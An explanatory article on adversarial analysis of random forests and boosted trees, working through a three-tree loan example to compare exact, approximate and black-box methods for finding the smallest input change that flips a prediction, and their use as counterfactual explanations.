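# Interpretable adversarial analysis of random forests: explaining single predictions and whole models

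## What are a random forest, an adversarial example, and a local or global explanation?

A random forest is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts an input by a series of simple comparisons. Forests are a standard choice for data that comes in tables, such as loan applications or insurance records. A single tree is easy to read. Several hundred trees together are not, so researchers have looked for indirect ways of finding out what a given forest does. Adversarial analysis is one of them: the analyst looks for a change to an input that makes the forest give a different answer. Security researchers use the search to measure how easily someone could fool a model. It can also serve as explanation, since knowing what would have changed a decision is one way of knowing why it came out as it did. Whether that kind of knowledge concerns a single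 decision or the forest as a whole depends a good deal on what one means by the terms. (Watson, Kapar and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Random Forests for Density Estimation and Generative Modeling*, use the name "adversarial random forest" for a different thing, a method that models the distribution of a data set and generates synthetic records from it.)

### How a tree and a forest reach an answer

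A decision tree starts at a root node. Each internal node compares one feature of the input, such as income, with a value called a threshold. In the convention of *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the input goes to the left child if the feature's value is at most the threshold and to the right child otherwise. This continues until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output, either a class label or a number.

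In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) defined a random forest as a collection of such trees in which each tree casts one vote and the most popular class wins. Voting only helps if the trees differ, and Breiman's method makes them differ in two ways. Each tree grows on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement that leaves out about a third of the training records. At each node, the training algorithm considers only a small random group of features. People accept a model they cannot read because a forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. On a letter-recognition data set with 26 classes, Breiman estimated the error of individual trees at 19.8 per cent, against 3.5 per cent for a forest of 100.

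A leaf can store the share of its training records that belong to each class. *Ensembles*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes a forest that averages these shares over its trees instead of counting votes. The two rules can disagree. Suppose three trees give approval shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Two of the shares are below 0.5, so a majority vote gives refusal, but the average is 0.57, which gives approval. An adversarial example that works against a voting forest may therefore fail against an averaging forest with the same trees.

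Random forests are one kind of tree ensemble. Another is gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Much of the work on adversarial analysis covers both. With two classes, either kind of model classifies an input by adding up one leaf value per tree and comparing the total with a cut-off.

### A loan forest with three trees

For example, a lender might use a forest with three trees and two features, income and debt, both in thousands. The trees decide by majority vote. Applicant A has an income of 45 and a debt of 24, and applicant B has an income of 30 and a debt of 35.

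| Tree | Approves if | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | income above 50 | refuse | refuse |
| Tree 2 | debt at most 20 | refuse | refuse |
| Tree 3 | income above 40 and debt at most 30 | approve | refuse |
| Forest | at least two trees approve | refuse (1 vote) | refuse (0 votes) |

To find everyone whom the forest would approve, go through the pairs of trees that could make up a majority. Trees 1 and 3 both approve when income is above 50 and debt is at most 30. Trees 2 and 3 both approve when income is above 40 and debt is at most 20. Trees 1 and 2 both approve when income is above 50 and debt is at most 20, but anyone who meets those conditions also satisfies tree 3, so this pair adds nobody new. The forest therefore approves exactly when

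- income is above 50 and debt is at most 30, or
- income is above 40 and debt is at most 20.

No single tree contains this rule. It only comes out of the vote.

The approval region has straight edges and square corners, as does the region for any forest whose nodes each test one feature. Chen and colleagues explain why by working out the set of inputs that can reach each node. At the root, this is the whole input space. Each split then cuts the set along one feature, so every leaf ends up with one interval per feature, and these intervals define its leaf box. For example, the box of the leaf where tree 3 approves contains incomes above 40 and debts up to 30.

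An input lands in one leaf of each tree, so it lies where the boxes of those leaves overlap. The overlap is itself a box, and the forest gives the same output everywhere inside it because each tree does. Chen and colleagues also prove that if every pair of boxes overlaps, then all of them have a region in common, so one can check the boxes two at a time.

In the loan forest, trees 1 and 2 have two leaves each, and tree 3 has three if it compares income first, which makes twelve combinations of leaves. Four are impossible because they would require an income both above 50 and at most 40, or a debt both at most 20 and above 30, so eight boxes remain. The next table gives the number of approving votes in each part of the plane. The two zeros in the bottom row belong to the same box.

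| | Debt at most 20 | Debt above 20, up to 30 | Debt above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Income above 40, up to 50 | 2 | 1 (applicant A) | 0 |
| Income at most 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 (applicant B) |

Raising A's income from 45 to exactly 50 would not change the count. Slightly above 50, the count jumps from one to two and the loan is approved. The forest's output is a step function, flat inside each box with a possible jump at the edge, so it has no useful gradient. But this flatness also means that a search can cover all of the infinitely many possible applicants by checking only eight boxes.

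### Adversarial examples and what counts as a small change

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input on which the model's prediction flips. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the search for the best one as an optimisation problem. Given an input $x$, a classifier $c$ and a distance $d$, find the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x).$$

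The distance can stand for the attacker's costs. A spammer, for example, wants to get past the filter with small and cheap edits. Three distances matter most here:

- The number of changed features, or $L_0$ distance. Minimising it favours a change to very few features, of whatever size.
- The Euclidean distance, or $L_2$: square each change, add up the squares and take the root. It favours small changes and tolerates spreading them over more features.
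- The largest single change, or $L_\infty$. It favours spreading the change evenly, because altering a second feature costs nothing until that alteration exceeds the first.

Kantchelian and colleagues also use the sum of the absolute changes ($L_1$), which keeps the change to few features while limiting its size. For features that can only be 0 or 1, minimizing $L_1$ or $L_2$ gives the same solutions as minimizing $L_0$, and $L_\infty$ is always 1.

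Applicant A can get the loan by cutting debt from 24 to 20, a change of 4, or by raising income from 45 to just over 50, a change of slightly more than 5. Cutting debt is the smaller change by both Euclidean distance and largest single change. The two options tie on the number of features changed, since each changes one. Applicant B has to change both features. Reaching an income just over 40 and a debt of 20 takes changes of about 10 and 15, for a Euclidean distance of 18.0. Reaching an income just over 50 and a debt of 30 takes changes of about 20 and 5, for a Euclidean distance of 20.6.

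For some inputs, the best change depends on which distance is used. Someone with an income of 38 and a debt of 25 could get approval by raising income alone by a little over 12, which is the best solution when counting the number of features changed. By Euclidean distance, it is much better to raise income by 2 and cut debt by 5, a distance of about 5.4.

The choice of units also affects which adversarial example is nearest. If A's debt is measured in dollars and income stays in thousands of dollars, the distance to the example that changes debt rises to 4,000, while the distance to the one that changes income is still 5. Reporting the nearest adversarial example for a table of mixed features therefore involves a choice of scale, even if that choice goes unstated. Kantchelian and colleagues explicitly account for such choices in the $L_0$ case by letting each feature have its own weight.

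Leaf boxes make all these distances easy to compute. For each feature, the gap is zero if the input's value lies in the box's interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end. Combining the gaps gives the distance to the box. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) shows that this calculation takes time proportional to the number of features for any $L_p$ distance. With a single tree, one can therefore measure the distance to every leaf that gives a different answer and keep the smallest.

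### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) instead wanted to use changed inputs to help people understand, contest or act on automated decisions about them. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. Such a counterfactual explanation shows a person what change to the input would have altered the prediction, with all other variables held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but Wachter and colleagues add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the closest one, since some things about a person are easier to change than others.

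The explanation for applicant A would be that a debt of 20 instead of 24 would have secured the loan. The search for an adversarial example returned the same input. Is an explanation of this kind the same thing as an adversarial example?

*Semantics and explanation (2020)* treats counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent because both look for the closest input that the model puts in another class. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that the optimisation problems are similar but says the terms are not interchangeable. Attackers, especially those who work with images, want a change that nobody notices and seldom care whether a real person could make it. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare popular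 methods of both kinds, identify conditions under which they are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) makes the most careful attempt to separate the two concepts. For Freiesleben, a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, whether or not the model classifies it correctly, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough but must be misclassified. In his thought experiment, a classifier is right about every input that has a right answer. It would have no adversarial examples because nobody could fool it, but one could still find a counterfactual, such as the nearest image that it labels 9 instead of 3.

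That seems right as a point about the concepts, but it is hard to apply to a forest like the lender's. The test requires a true label for the changed input, and the three trees don't determine whether a person with an income of 45 and a debt of 20 should get a loan. The formal definitions that Kantchelian and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give for tree ensembles require only that a small change flip the prediction, presumably because such a change should leave the right answer the same. That assumption is safe for a picture of a digit but less so for a loan, since paying off debt may be a good reason to approve someone. Freiesleben objects to using the user's intentions to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, but without true labels there is little else to use. The same changed record is an adversarial example when the aim is to test or fool the forest and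 a counterfactual explanation when the aim is to inform someone.

### Local, global and pooled explanations

A local explanation explains why the model gave its answer on one input. For applicant A, the explanation could be that the forest refused the application because income was not above 50 and debt was above 20, and that correcting either one would have been enough for approval. The last part is false for applicant B, who would have only tree 1's vote with an income of 60 and the same debt, and only tree 2's vote with a debt of 20 and the same income.

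A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs. The approval region is a complete global explanation of the loan forest, and it fits into two lines. Real forests can rarely be described completely in so little space. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) worked with the Dutch insurer Achmea on a model that combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each, with 1.3 million decisions in all. A readable global explanation of a model that size has to leave out detail. It may be a score for each feature's importance, which Breiman included in the original method, or a simpler model that imitates the forest.

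One can also build a global summary by counting or averaging many local explanations, which is called a pooled explanation here. Partial dependence, a common way of plotting a feature's influence, is an example. For a single record, a curve shows how the model's output changes as one feature varies over its range and the others stay fixed. This curve is local because it belongs to that record. Averaging the curves of all the training records gives the global version. Freiesleben lists partial dependence among the global methods, which is fair in that the averaged plot describes the whole model, though it is built from curves for single records.

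For income, with only A and B in the pool, A's curve shows refusal up to 50 and approval above. B's curve shows refusal throughout, because a debt of 35 rules out both tree 2 and tree 3. The average is zero up to 50 and one half above it, and the plot doesn't show that debt determines which of the two applicants would benefit from a higher income. The result also depends on who is in the pool. Adding an applicant with a debt of 10 creates a new step at 40. Collaris and colleagues ran into the first problem at Achmea, where the model had several "strategies" for detecting fraud and averaging over the local effects lost them. Plotting every record's curve separately would keep such differences visible, but 40,000 insurance policies would require 40,000 lines.

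## Why do gradient attacks fail on a forest, and what replaces them?

For the loan forest, checking all eight boxes is enough to find the nearest adversarial example. A forest with hundreds of trees has far too many boxes to check, and a workable search has to skip nearly all of them. Attackers can't guide this search with a gradient, as they would on a neural network, so they have to use either the forest's outputs or the thresholds and leaf values stored in its trees.

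### What a gradient attack follows

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The scores vary smoothly with the input. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, write a typical attack as a search for the $x$ that minimises

$$d(x, x_0) + c \cdot \max\Big\{Z_{y_0}(x) - \max_{i \neq y_0} Z_i(x),\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

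where $x_0$ is the original input, $y_0$ is its class and $Z_i$ is the score for class $i$. The distance $d$ keeps the change small. The other term measures the lead of the original class over its closest rival, and it turns negative once the prediction flips. The constant $\kappa$ stops the attack from gaining anything by pushing further than it needs to, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

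Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient of this expression, which is how fast it rises or falls as each feature changes. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the expression, then computes the gradient again and repeats. The fast gradient sign method stops after one step, while projected gradient descent takes many and, after each one, pulls the input back if it has moved beyond a maximum distance from the original.

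Suppose the lender used a smooth score instead of a forest, and approved anyone whose income minus debt exceeded 20. Applicant B, with an income of 30 and a debt of 35, scores −5. At any income and debt, an extra unit of income adds one point and an extra unit of debt removes one. An attacker who follows this slope raises B's income and cuts B's debt in equal steps, and B is approved once income rises just above 42.5 and debt falls just below 22.5.

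The loan forest has no such slope. Refusal leads by three votes throughout B's box, so the gradient of the lead is zero. Only the distance term remains, and it is smallest at B's own record, so the attack stays where it began. A bigger step may not help. Raising B's income to 41 moves B into a different box, but that box has no approving votes either. A forest that averages class shares has more, smaller jumps, but it is just as flat between them.

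Attackers sometimes train a smooth substitute that imitates the model and attack the substitute instead. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that this usually requires much larger changes to the input and often fails.

### Searching with the model's answers alone

Opt-attack, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, needs no access to the trees. The attacker submits inputs and sees only the predicted class. The idea is to stop asking how the prediction changes near $x_0$, since it doesn't, and to ask how far one must travel in a given direction $\theta$ before it changes:

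$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\Big(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\Big) \neq y_0\Big\}.$$

The model $f$ only returns class labels, but $g$ is a distance, and it usually changes gradually as the direction turns. To measure it, the attacker queries points at regular intervals along the line until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the last interval. To find out which way to turn, the attacker adds a small random vector $u$ to the direction and measures again:

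$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta} \, u.$$

Cheng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005 and average 20 such estimates before each change of direction. Each estimate needs its own line search, so the attack soon requires thousands of queries.

For B, a useful direction must both raise income and cut debt. The next table shows how the distance to approval depends on the mix of the two changes.

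| Debt cut per unit of extra income | Distance to approval | Point where approval begins (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.6 | 50, 30 |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 50, 25 |
| 0.75 | 25.0 | 50, 20 |
| 1 | 21.2 | 45, 20 |
| 1.5 | 18.0 | 40, 20 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 40, 15 |

The distance has two local minima. A search that starts with a mix above 0.75 can reach 18.0, the true minimum for Euclidean distance. One that starts below 0.75 ends at 20.6, because every small change in direction from there increases the distance. The attacker can only avoid getting stuck there by starting from several directions.

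Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps that Opt-attack needs to reach a stationary point, a direction from which no small turn helps. Both low points in the table are stationary points, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the nearest adversarial example. The main version of the proof also assumes that $g$ is smooth. For a forest, $g$ has kinks, such as the one at 1.5, where the line meets a corner of the approval region. A weaker bound allows kinks but not jumps, and $g$ can also jump for a forest, because a line that narrowly misses a small box has to continue to the next one.

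The experiments on trees used gradient-boosted models, not random forests. On HIGGS, a data set of simulated particle collisions, the average Euclidean distance fell from 0.35 after about 4,200 queries to 0.17 after about 29,600. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it fell from 0.61 after about 5,100 queries to 0.55 after about 32,200. Cheng and colleagues concluded that boosted trees are vulnerable even though people regard tree models as easy to interpret, but they did not know how much closer the nearest adversarial examples were. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) later measured this for Sign-OPT, a successor to Opt-attack. On a boosted model for MNIST, Sign-OPT's largest change to any pixel was on average 13.9 times the minimum necessary. An explanation based on such an example would greatly overstate how much has to change to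 alter the prediction.

### An exact answer from integer programming

Someone who can read the trees can do much better. Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search for the nearest adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables limited to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems, so the main task is to express the forest in this form.

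For applicant B, the description begins with one variable for each comparison in the trees. Let $p_{40}$ equal 1 if the changed income is at most 40 and 0 otherwise, and define $p_{50}$ in the same way. Let $q_{20}$ and $q_{30}$ do the same for debts of at most 20 and at most 30. Kantchelian and colleagues call these predicate variables. An income of at most 40 is also at most 50, so the programme needs consistency constraints:

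$$p_{40} \le p_{50}, \qquad q_{20} \le q_{30}.$$

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the changed input ends there. Write $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ for the approving leaves of the three trees. Tree 1 approves when income is above 50 and tree 2 when debt is at most 20, so

$$a_1 = 1 - p_{50}, \qquad a_2 = q_{20}.$$

Tree 3 has one approving leaf and two refusing leaves, $r$ for a low income and $s$ for a high debt. Its constraints are

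$$a_3 + r + s = 1, \qquad r = p_{40}, \qquad a_3 \le q_{30} \le 1 - s.$$

The comparison at the root fixes $r$ exactly, because every input passes through the root. The debt comparison is lower in the tree and gives only inequalities, because an applicant with a low income never reaches it. Kantchelian and colleagues let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1, since the constraints already force them to be 0 or 1 once the predicate variables are. The solver then has fewer variables to branch on.

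The misclassification constraint requires the forest to change its answer:

$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 \ge 2.$$

What remains is the distance. Under the largest single change, the programme minimises a variable $b$ that must be at least as large as the change in each feature. B's income has to rise by 0, 10 or 20, depending on which thresholds it must pass, and B's debt has to fall by 0, 5 or 15:

$$20 - 10p_{40} - 10p_{50} \le b, \qquad 5q_{30} + 10q_{20} \le b.$$

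(An income must end slightly above its threshold, and Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001 for this. It makes no difference to the answer here.)

Solvers handle such programmes by branch and bound. They first let the variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear programme that they can solve quickly. For B, the minimum is then $b = 12$, reached when $p_{40}$ and $p_{50}$ are both 0.4 and $q_{20}$ and $q_{30}$ are both 0.8. No applicant can be partly below a threshold, but 12 is still a lower bound on the true answer. The solver next splits the problem on one of the fractional variables, say $p_{50}$. If it is 0, income must exceed 50 and $b$ is at least 20. If it is 1, tree 1 refuses, so trees 2 and 3 must both approve, and the smallest possible $b$ is 15. The exact answer is therefore 15, and B has to bring debt down to 20 and income above 40. Any income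 in that range up to 45 gives the same distance.

The same construction works for the other distances. Each feature's contribution to the distance has one possible value per interval between its thresholds, so these values can be computed beforehand and attached to the predicate variables. For Euclidean distance, the programme minimises the sum of the squared changes. Further constraints can exclude inputs that make no sense. If several yes-or-no features encode a single category, for instance, one constraint ensures that exactly one of them is on.

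### Why no method is fast on every forest

The programme grows only in proportion to the forest, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a tree ensemble gives a certain answer on any input, regardless of its distance from the original. An algorithm that always solved this problem in time polynomial in the size of the model would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

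The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which one must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three conditions by "or", such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$ or $x_2$". Kantchelian and colleagues build one tree per clause. Exactly one path through each tree represents the case where its clause is false, and that path ends in a leaf with the value $-m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses. All other leaves have the value 1. The trees add up to $m$ if an assignment satisfies every clause, and to at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$ if any clause fails. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the original problem.

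These trees have unequal leaf values, which a forest that counts votes doesn't allow, but a small change extends the result to such forests. Each clause tree votes yes or no, and $m - 1$ added trees always vote no. The majority vote is then yes only if all $m$ clause trees vote yes.

Such a result concerns the worst case and leaves open how hard the problem is for the forests that people actually train. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where the task was to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. They used 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images, each with 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Their random forest had 80 trees with a depth of up to 22 and misclassified 0.20 per cent of the test images. A boosted model with 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25 per cent, as did a neural network and a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each input with selected training examples.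 They chose every model's settings on the test images, so these error rates are somewhat optimistic. They then looked for the nearest adversarial example to each of 100 images that all the models had classified correctly.

The solver found exact answers for the forest and the boosted trees. Despite their accuracy, both ranked at the bottom for robustness under all four distances. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use gradient and greedy searches, which may miss the nearest example and so make a model look more robust than it is. That weakens the comparison with those two models. But the researchers also solved the problem exactly for linear classifiers and for a model that combines many of them, and both tree models were less robust than these.

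Zhang and colleagues tested different models on the same pair of digits, measuring distance as the largest change to any one pixel. The exact minimum distance averaged 0.121 for a forest of 1,000 shallow trees, about an eighth of the range from black to white, and 0.065 for a boosted model.

The solver does not always finish. Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a boosted model over 1,000 rounds on more than 11 million of its own adversarial examples, each with at most 28 altered pixels. On this model, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. The best examples it found in an hour suggested that the model had become harder to fool by changing a few pixels but easier to fool under the other three distances.

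To produce so many adversarial examples, they used a quick approximate method that repeatedly changes whichever single feature helps most. In place of the missing gradient, it computes how much the total would jump at each threshold of every feature, visiting each node of a tree at most once. For B, raising income above 50 and cutting debt to 20 are tied as the best first move, each gaining one vote. The method makes one of these changes and then the other, which brings the count to three. B ends with an income just over 50 and a debt of 20. The method has changed as few features as possible, but it has raised income by twice as much as B needs.

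### Moving between combinations of leaves

That endpoint is a good starting point for the leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues. A leaf tuple lists one leaf from each tree and is valid if the boxes of those leaves overlap. The attack starts from an input, usually a distant one, that already flips the prediction and works back towards the original. At each step it considers every valid tuple that differs from the current one in a single tree. Among those that still flip the prediction, it moves to the one nearest to the original input, and it stops when none is nearer than the current tuple.

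For B, the starting tuple has all three trees approving. The nearest point in its box is an income just over 50 and a debt of 20, so the largest single change is about 20. There are two ways to change one leaf:

- Tree 1 switches to refusal. Income now lies above 40 and up to 50, and debt is still at most 20. Trees 2 and 3 still approve, and the largest change is 15.
- Tree 2 switches to refusal. Debt now lies above 20 and up to 30, and income is still above 50. Trees 1 and 3 still approve, but the largest change is about 20.

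Tree 3 cannot switch, because it approves everyone with an income above 50 and a debt of at most 20. The attack therefore changes tree 1's leaf, which brings the distance down to 15. Switching tree 2 or tree 3 to refusal would now lose the majority, and restoring tree 1's approval would bring the distance back to 20. The attack therefore stops at 15, the exact answer the integer programme gave.

A different starting point leads to a worse result. If trees 1 and 3 approve and tree 2 refuses, the distance is again about 20. The only neighbour that keeps the loan approved is the one where all three trees approve, and it is no closer, so the attack stops, although a tuple at distance 15 is two changes away. Zhang and colleagues prove that the final tuple is better than some tuples that differ from it in several trees. But the proof only covers combinations of leaves that occur in neighbours closer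 to the original input, and tree 2's approving leaf occurs in none of them. In practice, they run the attack from 20 random starting points, keep the best result, and apply small random changes when it gets stuck.

The attack is fast mostly because it considers only the trees that hold the current point in place, which are those with a threshold exactly where the point lies. In B's starting box, these are tree 1 (income 50) and tree 2 (debt 20). Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack can ignore all other trees without missing any closer neighbour. On a boosted model for MNIST with 400 relevant trees, it examined about 368 neighbours per step on average and stopped after about 159 steps.

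Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler moves on that model, using Euclidean distance and no random changes. Moving one feature at a time was faster but got stuck early, at an average distance of 0.229 compared with 0.108 for the leaf-tuple attack. Jumping to any leaf of any tree and then repairing the tuple reached 0.081 but took over 20 times as long.

They compared the attack with the integer programme on nine data sets. The results below are for random forests, with the size of a perturbation measured by the largest change to any single feature and features scaled from 0 to 1.

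| Data set | Exact distance | Leaf-tuple distance | Exact time per input | Leaf-tuple time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.054 s | 0.002 s |
| MNIST | 0.009 | 0.010 | 21.4 s | 0.056 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.032 | 0.036 | 34.1 s | 0.084 s |
| Covertype | 0.048 | 0.048 | 72.2 s | 0.037 s |
| HIGGS | 0.006 | 0.007 | 20.9 s | 0.011 s |

The attack came within 17 per cent of the exact distance on all nine forests, and rounding may account for much of the gap where the distances are smallest. Under Euclidean distance, it came within 7 per cent. On boosted trees, it saved more time but was sometimes less precise. For HIGGS, the exact method took 52 minutes per input, while the attack reached the same average distance in 0.036 seconds. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack changed the most-altered pixel by about twice as much as necessary.

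However, these forests were fairly easy targets. No tree was deeper than eight levels, and the MNIST forest labelled only 90.7 per cent of digits correctly. The near-perfect results may not extend to forests with fully grown trees, such as the one Kantchelian and colleagues used. Each average also covers only 100 inputs.

### Building a combination one tree at a time

The integer programme returns nothing until it finds an answer, and the leaf-tuple attack cannot prove that no closer adversarial example exists. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduces Veritas, a search that can be stopped at any time and still gives bounds on the true answer. It fixes a maximum change $\delta$ and bounds how far the forest's output can move within that range. If the highest possible output is below the cut-off, no adversarial example exists within the range.

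Veritas starts with an empty list and adds one leaf per tree, in order, keeping only lists whose boxes overlap. It ranks each unfinished list $s$ by

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For every tree still to come, $h(s)$ adds the highest value of any leaf that is compatible with the list. This estimate can be too high but never too low. Veritas always extends the list with the highest $f$, so the first complete list it produces is the best one possible. Computer scientists know this strategy as A* search.

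If each of B's features can change by at most 14, income can reach 44 and debt can fall to 21. Trees 1 and 2 cannot approve anyone in that range, so the estimate for the empty list is one vote. The loan needs two, so Veritas can prove that B stays refused without choosing any leaves. With a maximum change of 16, income can reach 46 and debt can fall to 19. The estimate rises to two votes, and the search confirms it by combining tree 1's refusing leaf with the approving leaves of trees 2 and 3. The smallest change that gets B approved must therefore lie between 14 and 16, and repeatedly halving that interval converges on 15.

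If time runs out, the highest $f$ among the unfinished lists is still an upper bound on the output. To get a lower bound as well, Veritas multiplies $h$ by a factor $\epsilon$ below 1, which favours lists that are nearly complete. Every complete list corresponds to a real input, so the forest's output for that input is a lower bound on the best possible output. The best possible output is at most that lower bound divided by $\epsilon$. As the search continues, $\epsilon$ rises and the two bounds get closer.

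Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE, a method by Chen and colleagues that combines whole trees in pairs and gives only bounds unless it runs to completion. They ran 1,260 searches on a boosted model for MNIST, each for the nearest example of a chosen wrong digit. Veritas found a provably exact distance in 99 per cent of them. It reached MERGE's best bound faster than MERGE did in 98 per cent of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59 per cent. These tests all used boosted trees, although Veritas applies equally to random forests.

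Veritas can also search without a starting input. Devos and colleagues used it to find a model's highest possible output. In another test, they took a model that estimates the chance of a goal in the next ten actions of a football match and asked when a backward pass raises that chance. The search returned a cut-back close to the goal. Such a question is about the whole model, but the answer is a single input, which doesn't show how the model treats backward passes in general.

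### Which methods researchers use

In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (NeurIPS 2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues describe the Kantchelian programme as still the most frequently used method for checking the robustness of tree ensembles and generating adversarial examples. They consider Veritas the fastest approximate attack, and they speed up both methods by first trying features that earlier examples often changed. On four boosted models, Veritas succeeded as often as the leaf-tuple attack and was 25 to 60 times faster. For MNIST, 10,000 searches took 0.8 minutes instead of 48.

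Two of the researchers who ran this comparison also created Veritas. The leaf-tuple attack is designed to make the distance as small as possible, whereas Veritas, as Cascioli and colleagues ran it, only had to find an adversarial example within a fixed maximum change. The comparison therefore shows which method is faster at establishing that a forest can be fooled, but gives little evidence about which one finds the smaller change.

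Cascioli and colleagues also ran the Kantchelian programme and Veritas on random forests. They used forests of 50 trees for Veritas but cut them to 25 for the programme because it took so long. The table gives the time for 10,000 searches.

| Data set | Kantchelian programme, 25 trees | Veritas, 50 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 25.7 min | 45 s |
| MNIST | 36.6 min | 3.3 min |
| Road safety | 45.2 min | 40.6 min |
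| Higgs | 5.1 h | 41.8 min |
| Prostate | stopped at 6 h, with 64 per cent of the inputs untried | 23.7 min |

Cascioli and colleagues found random forests harder to attack than boosted trees. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for the exact method, which took 21 seconds per input for their MNIST forest and over six minutes for their boosted model. Tree depth probably explains much of the difference. Cascioli and colleagues grew their forests to a depth of 10 and their boosted trees to at most 6, while Zhang and colleagues used a depth of 8 for both MNIST models. Whether an exact answer is practical to compute thus depends on the particular forest.

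When explaining a decision to someone, the choice of example may matter more than speed. Veritas looks for the input within the permitted range that flips the prediction most decisively. If each of B's features may change by up to 21, it returns the combination where all three trees approve. B would learn that income has to rise above 50, when just over 40 would have been enough. Cascioli and colleagues saw a similar effect on handwritten digits, where the programme's examples looked more like the original images than those from Veritas. A lender explains one refusal at a time and can usually wait a few seconds for the exact answer. If the solver takes too long, the leaf-tuple attack is the better substitute because it also aims for the smallest change.

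## How can changing one input until the forest's answer flips explain a prediction?

In *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) wanted to help the people who receive a prediction, whereas the searches described so far mostly serve people who want to fool a forest or measure how easily others could. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of a heart attack, and a doctor wants to know which changes, such as eating fewer carbohydrates a day, would make the model predict low risk. Their algorithm, feature tweaking, works on one record at a time, although one later paper associates it with global explanation.

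### Feature tweaking step by step

The algorithm needs the forest, one refused record, a cost function such as Euclidean distance, and a small tolerance $\epsilon$. It then goes through these steps:

1. Find the trees that voted to refuse. The other trees already give the desired answer, so the algorithm skips them.
2. In each refusing tree, list every path from the root to an approving leaf.
3. For each path, build a candidate by moving the features that the path tests just past their thresholds.
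4. Run each candidate through the whole forest and discard those that the forest still refuses.
5. Return the cheapest candidate that remains.

In step 3, if the path compares feature $i$ with the threshold $\theta_i$, the candidate's value is

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} \theta_i - \epsilon & \text{if the path requires } x_i \le \theta_i \\ \theta_i + \epsilon & \text{if the path requires } x_i > \theta_i. \end{cases}$$

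All other features keep their original values. Tolomei and colleagues first rescale each feature by its standard deviation so that the same tolerance works for every feature. In the loan forest, both features are in thousands, so a tolerance of 1 works for both. The table lists every candidate for the two applicants and measures the size of each change by Euclidean distance.

| Applicant | Path to an approving leaf | Candidate (income, debt) | Approving votes | Cost |
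|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (45, 24) | Tree 1: income above 50 | 51, 24 | 2 | 6 |
| A (45, 24) | Tree 2: debt at most 20 | 45, 19 | 2 | 5 |
| B (30, 35) | Tree 1: income above 50 | 51, 35 | 1 | 21 |
| B (30, 35) | Tree 2: debt at most 20 | 30, 19 | 1 | 16 |
| B (30, 35) | Tree 3: income above 40, debt at most 30 | 41, 29 | 1 | 12.5 |

Applicant A learns that reducing the debt by 5, to 19, would have secured the loan. Reducing it by 4, to 20, would have been enough, so A's answer overshoots by 1, which is exactly the tolerance.

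For B, every candidate changes one tree's vote to approval and leaves the other two votes unchanged. The algorithm initially sets its answer to the original record, so it returns B's record unchanged. Yet the forest would approve B with an income just above 40 and a debt of 20. Feature tweaking never tests that point because no single path produces both values. The debt comes from tree 2 and the income from tree 3.

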